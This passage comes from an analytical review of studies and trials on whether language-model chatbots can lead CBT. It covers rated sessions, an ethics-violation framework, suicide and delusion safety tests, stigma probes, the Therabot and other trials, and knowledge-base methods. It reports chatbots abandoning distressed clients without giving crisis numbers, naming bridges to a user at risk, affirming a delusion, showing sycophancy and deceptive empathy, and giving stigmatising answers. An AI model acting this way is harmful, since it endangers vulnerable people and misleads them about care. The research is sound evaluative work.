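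The researchers then recreated 27 real sessions, which clients had agreed to make public, with the model as the counsellor. They picked out the client's important messages and entered them one at a time. If the model asked how a thought made the client feel, the researchers replied with what the client had originally written about that feeling. Three licensed clinical psychologists scored both versions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale without being told which counsellor was human.

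| Skill (0 to 6) | Peer counsellors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Understanding | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Collaboration | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Pacing | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Guided discovery | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Focus on key thoughts and behaviours | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Application of CBT techniques | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The usual threshold for competence is a total score of 40, or an average of 3.6 per item. On these seven items, the volunteers averaged 3.8 and the model averaged 3.2.

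The model's sessions had a clearer structure than the volunteers'. It set an agenda, explained how thoughts affect feelings and stayed on the subject, while the volunteers sometimes wandered into small talk or pursued too many thoughts at once. One psychologist compared the model's approach to painting by numbers, which is how her supervisor had told beginners to start.

Iftikhar and colleagues conclude that the model adhered more closely to CBT's procedures. The scores only partly support this, because the model scored higher on setting an agenda but lower on applying CBT techniques. The psychologists complained that it gave long explanations and told clients what their distortion was instead of helping them find it, as a good volunteer would have.

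The model also missed context that the volunteer found. One client described panic attacks and mentioned having a child. The volunteer asked about the history of the attacks and worked out that the client had recently become a father and felt new expectations from his culture. The model didn't explore the subject.

The method put the model at a disadvantage in some ways. The clients' messages were replies to somebody else, so if the model had asked about the baby, it might have received no answer. Clients whose words are fixed in advance also can't collaborate, which must explain part of the low collaboration score. And because the researchers entered only the important messages, the model had less small talk to respond to. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that real clients would probably have answered the model differently, but they accepted this limitation to avoid testing the model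 on vulnerable people. The lecturing is harder to blame on the method, since the model determined the length of its own replies.

### A psychiatrist and ChatGPT with the same patient

In another comparison, the patient could respond to what the model wrote. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes how Acevedo and colleagues at Emory University ran two 45-minute text sessions with someone playing a patient. A psychiatrist experienced in CBT led one and ChatGPT-3.5 led the other, and both had the same case information. 75 mental health professionals, some of them trainees, rated the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved.

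| Judgement | Psychiatrist | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very skilful | 43% | 16% |
| Set an agenda that addressed the patient's problems | More than half | 28% |
| Understood the patient's internal reality | 36% | 19% |

The raters also found that ChatGPT more often asked too few questions or failed to follow up on an answer. They found its empathy generic, and some said the therapist sounded like an AI program.

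ChatGPT was worse than the psychiatrist at setting an agenda, the one skill in the table above on which GPT-4 had beaten the volunteers. The volunteers were weak at this, so they were easier to beat. GPT-4 also had instructions that the volunteers had refined over many months.

With 75 raters, we can be fairly sure how professionals see these two transcripts. But there was only one session of each kind, so another psychiatrist, or a second attempt by ChatGPT, might have produced a different result. ChatGPT-3.5 was also nearly three years old when the paper appeared, and Acevedo and colleagues note that more advanced systems might do better.

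### Live sessions with students

The most informative scores come from *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), because the clients were real people talking about their own problems. In the study, 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one session of CBT with a chatbot. For comparison, the researchers combined the results of 18 earlier studies in which raters had scored human therapists on the same scale.

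Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the study's participants were university students with problems such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. In each 30-minute session, one model talked to the student while a second followed the conversation and the clock and signalled when to move to the next phase. The first model made contact with the student, worked out what the problem was, applied a technique and closed the session. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts.

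The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1 out of 66, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists. This gap of 2.2 is not large, since raters of the same session often differ by a few points. The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. The human average suggests that many of the therapists' sessions also fell short of 40, perhaps close to half.

The comparison also depends on which human studies one uses. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means the chatbot scored lower.

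| Human studies | Number | Chatbot compared with therapists |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.30 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.52 |

The chatbot roughly matched the therapists in the best studies and beat those in the medium ones, so its overall deficit must come from the other six studies, which were presumably the weakest. The chatbot therefore did better than the overall figure suggests.

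The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on specific CBT techniques. The model in the recreated sessions was good at structure and poor at collaboration. One likely reason for the difference is that the students could reply to what the chatbot had written. The models, their instructions and the people they were compared with also differed.

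Guided discovery was a weakness in both studies. According to Dolan, Herbener's chatbot also had trouble identifying key beliefs and adapting its strategy to the individual. These are the skills that depend most on working out what keeps a particular person's problem going. Scholich and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared chatbots with therapists. The chatbots validated and reassured people but gave too much advice before asking enough questions.

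Herbener told Dolan that the variation between sessions had surprised the team. That variation makes an average near the threshold more worrying, because a client can't know beforehand whether a session will be good.

The raters knew they were scoring an AI, which could have made them harsher or more lenient. They also had only text, while the scale was designed for recordings. The human therapists were scored by other raters and treated other clients, many of whom may have been more seriously ill and so harder to treat. Herbener stresses that similar scores don't mean the chatbot is as effective as a therapist. He also says that assessing chatbots more fully may require entirely new methods that account for tendencies such as sycophancy. A rater could easily mistake constant agreement for warmth, especially in a single session.

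### Can a program be warm without deceiving anyone?

The psychologists who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues found the model cold, but they also objected to its warm phrases. They called statements such as "I understand" or "I see you" deceptive empathy, because the program has no experiences to draw on. The worry is that a client will believe someone cares and come to depend on the model.

The human counsellors often built trust by talking about themselves. One told a client that her own husband came from a culture where men are expected to provide for the family. A model can't truthfully say anything like this, and the volunteers decided not to give it an invented personality. If raters mark a model down for lacking personal warmth but also consider such warmth unethical in a model, training can't satisfy them.

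But a model can be warm without saying anything false. It could tell the person in our example, "You've been checking your phone since Tuesday, and she was the one who suggested the weekend." This shows attention to what the person has written without claiming to share the feeling. It may not work as well as a counsellor's own story, but it would avoid the ethical objection.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client, requires human characteristics such as an identity and a stake in what happens. A therapist can be hurt, embarrassed or sued, and chooses to keep working with the client. If the relationship helps because of these characteristics, a better model wouldn't solve the problem.

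Expert ratings of transcripts can't show whether it is what makes the relationship helpful to clients. Some people may benefit from well-chosen words even though they know a machine wrote them. Herbener treats this as an open question. Neither he nor Iftikhar's team has shown that clients were deceived, and the recreated sessions had no live clients.

### Fifteen ethical violations

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, compared the behaviour of models, including versions of GPT, Llama 3 and Claude 3, with professional rules such as those of the American Psychological Association. They used 110 sessions in which the seven peer counsellors acted as clients, 60 group discussions of these sessions held over 18 months, and the psychologists' reviews of the 27 recreated sessions. From the practitioners' comments, the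 researchers identified 15 types of violation and grouped them into five themes.

| Theme | What the practitioners saw |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | The model labelled quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. When a client was upset about breaking family rules and hurting her mother, it talked about self-worth. |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | It lectured clients, imposed solutions and agreed with harmful beliefs. |
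| Deceptive empathy | It wrote "Oh, dear friend. I see you." |
| Unfair discrimination | A counsellor's messages about women who had harmed someone were often flagged as breaking the rules, but similar messages about men were not. |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | When a lonely client said it was "too depressing", the model refused to help and gave no crisis number. |

This list is useful for checking a chatbot before release, but it doesn't show how often the faults happen. Iftikhar and colleagues did not count them, and a fault could be listed after appearing in very few sessions. The framework also shares most of its evidence with the earlier comparison, including all 27 recreated sessions, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

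Some of the examples are debatable. In one, a client says she feels that her father wishes she had never been born. The model replies that she has shared "a very significant pain" and calls the belief a feeling. The psychologists considered this a serious case of reinforcing an unhealthy belief. But the client may have been right about her father, and a therapist might also begin this way and test the belief later. The reply becomes a failure if that test never comes, which is another reason to judge whole sessions rather than single replies.

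The practitioners use "gaslighting" for replies that wrongly suggest people are causing their own problems. One counsellor objected to a reply stating that the counsellor's own actions were contributing to a mental health problem. But CBT teaches that behaviour can keep a problem going. Pointing this out can be useful, but wrongly suggesting it is cruel, so the model needs a good deal of information about the person first.

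### Delusions, suicidal hints and stigma

A therapist who leads treatment has to notice when the planned exercise no longer fits. In the recreated sessions, the model tended to end the conversation when explicit words such as "depression" or "suicide" came up, without directing the person to a crisis line. The psychologists agreed that the model shouldn't treat problems beyond its competence, but said abandoning a distressed person could do more damage.

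The volunteers did no better on this point. They carried on when they should have referred the client to a professional, and one described self-harm as a normal response to stress. Neither the volunteers nor the model picked up on a client who felt worthless and had "nothing other than drugs". A comparison with volunteers therefore sets a low standard for safety.

Moore and colleagues tested safety more directly. They wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. In one, a person who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges in New York. In another, someone who believes they are dead can't understand why everybody treats them normally. For each message, the researchers wrote a yes-or-no question to judge whether a reply was appropriate, such as whether the reply named any bridges.

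In a separate experiment, 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models all stayed below 80 per cent. The models nearly always responded well to mania, and GPT-4o always responded well to hallucinations. The models responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o did so for delusions only about 45 per cent of the time. Five public chatbots that people could find by searching for therapy responded appropriately about half the time, though this figure is rough because each chatbot received only ten messages.

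The message about bridges is a good test of whether a model detects a danger the person hasn't stated. Losing a job and asking about bridges are each ordinary, but the combination is worrying. When Moore and colleagues put the message into a real therapy transcript, GPT-4o apparently detected that something was wrong, because it suggested contacting a mental health professional, but it still named several bridges.

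The test for delusions was stricter. A reply passed only if it told the person, who believed they were dead, that they were probably alive. All the models failed, though they asked to hear more. Asking before contradicting someone is normal in guided discovery, so this alone doesn't seem very alarming. But Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, treated the delusion as fact, which no version of CBT would recommend. It sympathised with the person's difficult feelings "after passing away".

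Moore and colleagues also tested models for stigma. They gave the models 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, then asked questions from an American survey of public attitudes, such as whether the model would work closely with the person or be happy for them to marry into the family. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38 per cent of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75 per cent. Neither did so for everyday troubles. Every model except the smallest Llama 3.1 tended to give harsher answers about alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than about depression.

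It is unclear what these answers mean for treatment. A model has no family, so the question about marriage doesn't apply to it, and when forced to choose an answer it may repeat attitudes common in its training text. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict other behaviour. The finding would matter a great deal if the same model discouraged a client with schizophrenia from applying for a job. Testing for that would be easy and more informative than asking about marriage.

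For the main results, the researchers gave the models detailed instructions based on ten clinical guidelines, and these greatly improved the replies to the ten messages. Someone who opens a general chatbot and starts talking wouldn't have the benefit of those instructions.

### A narrower treatment that went better

The strongest evidence that a model can get through a structured session comes from behavioural activation. *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2025) tested Cady, a chatbot built on GPT-4o for young people with depression. Cady also has other modules, including cognitive restructuring, but the researchers tested only the first session of behavioural activation.

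That session has seven phases. Cady asks about the person's mood and explains how activities affect feelings. It then helps the person choose enjoyable or meaningful activities and put them into a plan. Next, they discuss what might get in the way, choose a reward, and review the plan. Each phase has its own instructions, and the program checks that Cady has completed one phase before starting the next.

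Kuhlmeier and colleagues didn't want to try an unproven chatbot on people with depression, so they had language models play the clients. They started with five descriptions of patients aged 15 to 29 from a clinic's training materials and wrote mild, moderate and severe versions of each. They also varied characteristics such as age, gender, willingness to share personal information and attitude to chatbots. From the 2,112 artificial clients this produced, they drew 48 at random while keeping a balance of types. Ten psychotherapists rated the conversations.

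The ratings were encouraging. Kuhlmeier and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can successfully carry out this kind of structured treatment, and they report promising safety results. The therapists' main criticism was that the activity plans, the part of the session that depends most on the individual, weren't always appropriate. A plan to go running three times a week might help one person but lead to another failure for someone who can barely get out of bed.

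This result deserves as much weight as the failures because behavioural activation works about as well for depression as full CBT does, and it needs much less guided discovery than restructuring. If models are poor at leading people to a new belief but good at helping them plan a week, activation may be the better treatment to automate. The models outperformed the trainees in Hannover on questions about activation.

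But Cady did not fully lead therapy, because its designers had already chosen the treatment, the order of its phases and the conditions for moving on. Cady didn't have to decide whether activation suited the client, or switch to restructuring when it didn't. Similarly, Herbener's chatbot relied on a second model to move it through the session. These designs are sensible and seem to work better than leaving everything to one model with a long list of instructions, but they make Cady more like a self-guided exercise than a therapist.

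### Which failures will newer models fix?

Most of the models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and some of their faults are probably specific to models of that period. The peer counsellors saw models lose track of thoughts that a client had mentioned early in the session. Llama 2, the oldest model in Moore's tests, could process only about 3,000 words at once, fewer than many hour-long conversations contain. Current models can process many sessions at once, so they are much less likely to lose track of early remarks, though they may still fail to identify which ones matter.

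Ending the conversation when someone mentions depression is also a crude safeguard that developers can replace with a better one, as the designers of Thought-GPS did. Moore and colleagues found that Llama 2 handled the ten messages much worse than the newer models, though among the newer models, larger ones weren't clearly safer. A model from late 2026 might no longer name the bridges, but developers can easily correct a famous example without solving the general problem.

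Weak guided discovery seems more persistent, appearing in both the recreated sessions from 2024 and Herbener's 2026 paper. The professionals who reviewed Wang and colleagues' restructuring chatbot also complained about too much advice and positivity. Kim and colleagues showed that instructions can increase the number of questions in a model's replies, but guided discovery also requires choosing the right next question and recognizing when the person's answer is only polite. Herbener's chatbot ran on local computers, so it was probably smaller than the leading commercial models, and a stronger model might have done better. Sycophancy has fallen in some newer models but has not disappeared.

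Simulated clients can help developers find many of these faults. Developers can run thousands of them overnight and make them severely depressed, hostile or suicidal without putting anyone at risk. But the therapists in Kuhlmeier's study found its simulated clients only moderately authentic. A language model playing a client is likely to share the chatbot's tendency to go along with things, so it may accept a poor activity plan that a tired 17-year-old would quietly ignore.

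An artificial client can also hide only what its instructions tell it to. Real clients sometimes keep back the most important thing for weeks, or don't know what it is. Sometimes they agree just to end an awkward conversation, or stop coming without giving a reason. An artificial client also can't show whether a person would carry out the plan after the session or feel any better for it. Even the real students in Herbener's study had only one session each.

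## Do trials of therapy chatbots show that a model can lead treatment?

A session that experts score highly may still not help the client. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019, provides the best evidence that people get better when a model runs the conversations. The trial is also the most serious challenge to the view that models shouldn't lead therapy.

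### The Therabot trial

Therabot's developers further trained a language model on therapy dialogues selected by experts. The project took more than 100,000 hours of work, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Therabot follows "third-wave" CBT, which adds methods such as mindfulness and acceptance to older techniques, and it also uses cognitive restructuring and behavioural activation.

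*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot sent its users a prompt every day during those four weeks, and they could either answer it or start a conversation about something else. They could then keep using the chatbot without daily prompts until the final measurements at eight weeks.

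Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the best-known results: average reductions of 51 per cent in depressive symptoms, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages measure the total change among Therabot's users, including any improvement that would have happened without it. The table compares the average fall in depression scores in the two groups.

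| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The fall on the waiting list was 43 per cent as large as in the Therabot group after four weeks and 53 per cent as large after eight, so roughly half of the 51 per cent fall would probably have happened anyway. The remaining difference is still impressive because it exceeds the smallest change patients would notice, about 3 points. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) gives the effects as about 0.85 standard deviations for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating concerns, all of which count as large.

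People exchanged an average of 260 messages with Therabot over about six hours, as long as seven ordinary therapy sessions. They rated their working alliance with it at 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, which shows that many users felt something like an alliance. This doesn't refute Moore and colleagues' argument that a therapeutic alliance needs a human being with something at stake, because people can feel understood by a program that has no stake in them.

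### What a waiting list inflates

People often join a trial when they feel worst, and some would recover without treatment. Comparing users with people on a waiting list accounts for this, but not for the effects of expecting to improve, getting a daily reminder or putting feelings into words, all of which applied to Therabot's users. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they know treatment is coming, and so do worse than they otherwise would.

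In the network meta-analysis of face-to-face therapy for depression, full CBT had an advantage of 1.07 standard deviations over a waiting list but only 0.44 over usual care. The treatment was the same, so the gap of 0.63 comes from the comparison group. If Therabot's result were inflated by the same amount, its advantage over usual care would be about 0.2, though this estimate is crude because the trials differed in many ways. Therabot's 0.85 was also measured against a waiting list, so the fair comparison is with CBT's 1.07, not 0.44. By that standard, Therabot did a little worse than a therapist.

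It is reasonable to compare a therapy chatbot with a waiting list, because for many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project with Heinz, says the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But anyone who can open a therapy chatbot can also open a free workbook or an ordinary chatbot, so a trial needs to show that the therapy chatbot is better than those.

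### Who answered for risk?

Staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored every message. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times because of a safety concern and 13 times to correct a reply.

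The trial's 106 users averaged 260 messages each, or about 27,500 in total, and staff corrected roughly one in 2,100. These corrections were too few to explain the average improvement, and the model was responsible for most of whatever the conversations achieved.

Safety, by contrast, depends on the rare cases. The 28 interventions amount to about one for every four users. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions over a similar period, and an app without staff would make none. We can't tell from the trial what would have happened to those users if nobody had contacted them.

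Leading therapy means taking responsibility for risk and progress as well as choosing what to say. Therabot led the conversations, but researchers screened the participants and staff managed safety risks. The trial therefore supports letting a model lead conversations under close supervision. It doesn't show that the same model would be safe alone, let alone that other companies' chatbots would be. Jacobson told MedPath that the results don't validate commercial apps, most of which probably don't have trained staff monitoring conversations. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care.

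Heinz and colleagues also said larger clinical samples were needed to confirm the result. Dartmouth was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. A month later, VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) described Heinz's idea of a chatbot that accompanies patients through exercises assigned in a session, such as facing something they fear. The chatbot would assist in treatment led by a person.

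### Chatbots against workbooks, ChatGPT and group therapy

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* used a much stricter comparison, a digital workbook. Researchers from the company Limbic gave 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression the same CBT lessons and exercises, either in an app or in the workbook. People opened the app 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but they got no more relief than the workbook group. Both groups improved, so the app would probably have looked effective against a waiting list.

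Therabot might still have done better than a workbook, because the people who answered its advertisements may have wanted treatment more than Limbic's participants did. Limbic's participants came from a website where people take part in studies for pay, although they received nothing for using the app.

In a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) analysed 147 adults in three groups. They asked one group to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a therapy chatbot app. They asked another to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, talking to it as they would to an AI therapist. The third group received nothing. ChatMind used solution-focused therapy, which concentrates more on goals and small next steps than on unhelpful thoughts.

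Depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind, and 0.44 more with ChatGPT, than among people who received nothing. Neither chatbot significantly affected anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. In the ChatGPT group, 62 per cent completed all their sessions, compared with 39 per cent in the ChatMind group. Only 44 people used ChatMind and 60 used ChatGPT, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference between the chatbots. Still, developers should have to show that a therapy chatbot's structure adds something to a general chatbot, and this trial provides no evidence that ChatMind's did.

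The result most favourable to chatbots comes from a 12-week trial with university students in psychological distress. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety at the end than students in face-to-face group therapy. The comparison group was treated rather than left on a waiting list, but group therapy isn't the same as individual CBT. The therapist has to divide attention among several people, and some anxious students may find a group hard to attend or speak in. The investigators wrote that the technology is probably "best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

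### The trial with new and expectant mothers

By contrast, a trial with 400 participants in late 2026 appeared to show no mental health benefit from a chatbot called Rosie. Gallagher (2026) describes the trial in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The participants were from racial and ethnic minority groups and were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Researchers randomly assigned them to Rosie or to a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, neither depression nor anxiety scores differed significantly between the groups. Average depression scores were 0.23 points lower with Rosie (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher), and anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher (from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher).

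*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes the Spanish version of Rosie, which searches a collection of vetted health texts, ranks the results and then generates an answer. Its designers intended it to inform parents, reassure them about common symptoms and tell them when to seek care, not to provide psychotherapy.

Participants also had little distress to relieve. Half began with a depression score of 3 or less out of 27 and an anxiety score of 2 or less out of 21, so even a therapist would have had trouble improving their scores. The book club included optional contact with study staff, which may have helped the comparison group a little. The researchers paid Rosie's users 50 cents a question, up to $45, so their heavy use of it is weak evidence of how much they valued it.

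The trial therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a model can lead treatment for depression. It suggests that access to a helpful chatbot alone isn't enough to improve the mood of people who are mostly well. Within the Rosie group, parents who used the chatbot more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher, but worried parents probably ask more questions, which could explain the difference.

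### Scripted and generative chatbots in the pooled results

Most trials of CBT chatbots tested programs much simpler than Therabot. Im and Woo distinguish three kinds of chatbot. Rule-based chatbots follow scripts and decision trees. Hybrid chatbots add software that interprets what the user types, but still follow rules. Generative chatbots use a language model to write their replies.

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 randomised trials with 5,686 participants. The table gives the chatbots' advantage over the comparison groups in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last four rows show results at the end of treatment.

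| Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| All, at the end of treatment | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| All, at later follow-up | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | 0.19 (−0.04 to 0.43) |
| Rule-based chatbots | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) |
| "AI-based" chatbots | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39) |
| Active comparison | 0.60 (0.35 to 0.85) | 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.39) |
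| Passive comparison | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69) | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |

The table's "AI-based" group includes any chatbot that uses machine learning or language processing to interpret messages, such as the one in a 2017 trial of Woebot, so the table doesn't establish that generative chatbots are no better than scripted ones. Eight of the 13 trials that Gong and colleagues list as AI-based appeared before ChatGPT was released. They acknowledge that their review covers mostly older systems and can't be used to judge newer ones. The pooled trials include Limbic's but not Therabot's. The classification is also slightly inconsistent, since the text gives a total of 13 AI-based trials but the depression comparison includes 14.

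In the last two rows, chatbots did slightly better for depression against active comparisons than against waiting lists. This is surprising, because they should do worse against active comparisons if waiting lists inflate results. However, the difference isn't significant, and "active" comparisons include usual care and simple attention as well as real alternatives. The result also doesn't rule out inflation from waiting lists, because the two sets of trials tested different chatbots with different people.

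The effect also varied widely between trials. Gong and colleagues estimate that the true effect on depression in a new setting could range from 1.23 in the chatbot's favour to 0.13 against it. When they removed five outlying trials, the average rose to 0.65 and the range no longer included zero, which they take to mean the result is robust. But one of the five was the Limbic trial, so removing them discarded some of the most relevant evidence about generative chatbots. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, or very low for long-term anxiety, and recommend chatbots as a supplement to standard care.

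A second meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found an advantage of 0.40 for depression across ten studies and practically none for anxiety across eight (0.03, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.15). The two analyses are fairly consistent on depression, but the benefit for anxiety is small or absent, so Therabot's 0.84 for anxiety stands out. Therabot may be better than older chatbots, but a single trial against a waiting list can't establish that.

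Comparing two versions of one chatbot is the most direct way to find out what generative AI adds. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues assigned 160 adults to a generative or a scripted version of Woebot Health's chatbot. The trial lasted two weeks and focused on safety and user experience, so it couldn't establish which version treats depression better.

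### What a decisive trial would need

None of these trials randomly assigned some people to a model that leads treatment and others to the same model confined to exercises. The Limbic researchers came closest. Their app offers "guided sessions", in which the software explores the person's problem and recommends an exercise, as well as lessons and exercises that people can do without a session. But people chose whether to use the guided sessions, so we can't tell whether the sessions caused the larger fall in anxiety among those who used them.

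A decisive trial would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would use a model that selects what to work on and which technique to use, then follows up. The second would use the same model within a fixed set of exercises, such as thought records and activity plans. The third would take a course of internet-based CBT with written feedback from a therapist, to show whether either version of the model works as well as an existing treatment. All three groups should get the same number of reminders and the same access to staff, because differences in either could explain differences in outcomes.

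The trial would have to be large. It would need about 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. An average of 22 per cent of participants dropped out of the trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, so researchers would need to recruit about 500 per group, or 1,500 across three groups. That is ambitious but possible, since the Japanese trial of automated feedback enrolled 1,187.

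Eight weeks is too short to see whether people stay well. The Rosie trial followed its participants for a year, and a trial of treatment for depression should last at least that long. Interviewers who don't know which treatment a person received should assess symptoms, because people who know they are using a promising new chatbot may report more improvement than they otherwise would. Researchers could also give everyone a new upsetting thought to work through without help, to see whether the people using exercises had learned more.

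Trials need to give harms as much attention as benefits, and to ask both groups about them, because without a comparison researchers can't tell whether a chatbot's users report more problems. In the Limbic trial, a weekly survey asked both groups about new physical or mental health problems, and the app's users reported no more than the workbook's. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined the Rosie trial, those with the chatbot reported 40 per cent more pregnancy complications than those without it. The researchers suggest that Rosie may have made people more aware of symptoms, or that the result was chance.

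Serious harms may be too rare for even a large trial to detect. If 106 people use a chatbot and none is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users with no cases of serious harm, so monitoring would have to continue after the trial.

A new trial should also include people at higher risk. Limbic's trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. The new trial could start with milder cases and admit people with suicidal thoughts once early results suggested the chatbot was safe, with clinicians on call throughout.

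Testing an unsupervised chatbot on those people would be unethical, but researchers can still learn how it would perform alone. Automated safeguards could act first, while staff read every conversation and record each danger the safeguards missed. If staff kept finding such cases, the model would not be ready to work alone, no matter how much users improved on average. If the model leading treatment and the exercises worked equally well, the exercises would be the better choice, because a designer can check a fixed set of steps in advance.

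## Does a CBT knowledge base make generated therapy dialogue more plausible?

Developers can make a general-purpose model talk more like a CBT therapist by giving it a knowledge base of CBT texts to consult during the conversation, such as textbooks, treatment manuals or session transcripts. They hope that relevant passages will lead the model to use CBT techniques more often and invent things less often.

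Researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether the model's lines become more plausible, meaning closer to what a therapist would say. Plausibility is easy to measure because a program can compare thousands of generated lines with real ones. But a model can sound like a therapist and still use the wrong technique or miss a warning sign.

### How a model consults a book

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose the knowledge base is a CBT textbook, and someone types "She is sick of me."

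1. The program has already split the book into short passages. The developers of *Mind Companion* split three therapy manuals into passages of about 200 to 300 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. A second model has encoded each passage as a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The program encodes the new message in the same way and retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to it. Mind Companion also discards matches below a minimum similarity, because an irrelevant passage can do more harm than none.
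4. The program adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, along with its instructions and the recent conversation.
5. The model generates its reply.

The knowledge base gives the model text to consult but no further training, so it helps only if the encoder retrieves a relevant passage. A passage on mind reading would suit this message, but a poor encoder might choose one on health anxiety because of the word "sick". Neither passage would contain any information about Ruth.

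### Measuring resemblance to a therapist

In a typical test, researchers cut off a therapy session transcript after something the client says and have a model write the therapist's next line. They then compare this line with what the therapist actually said.

Suppose the therapist asked, "What makes you think she is sick of you?" and a model wrote an equally good question, "How else could you explain her silence?" ROUGE-1, a simple measure of shared words, gives the model's question 0.13 out of 1 because the only word it shares with the therapist's is "you". It gives 0.75 to "I think she is sick of you", which would be a terrible thing for a therapist to say.

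| Type of measure | Examples | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | Words and phrases shared with the therapist's line; METEOR also takes account of their order |
| Similarity of meaning | BERTScore, BLEURT | How close the two lines are in meaning, even if the words differ |
| Fluency | BartScore | Roughly, how natural another language model finds the text; scores are negative, and closer to zero is better |
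| Questioning | Proactive Questioning Ability (PQA) | The share of replies that ask the client something |
| Therapy skills | Items from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) | A judgement from 0 to 6 on each skill, made by an expert or, more often, by another model |

Measures of meaning are fairer to the good question, but using them still assumes that the therapist's line was the right one. *DiaCBT* (2025) argues for judging whole dialogues instead of comparing each turn with a fixed answer, which is what the studies of knowledge bases mostly do.

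### Four models with CBT books

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Possible to Conduct Cognitive Behavioral Therapy?*, collected 196 recordings of real and role-played CBT sessions from public video sites, containing 6,386 turns in total. The 150 English recordings were translated into Chinese to match the other 46. The researchers tested ChatGPT (version 3.5) and three Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, iFlytek Spark and Zhipu GLM. They tested each model both with the client's latest message alone and with five rounds of dialogue at a time.
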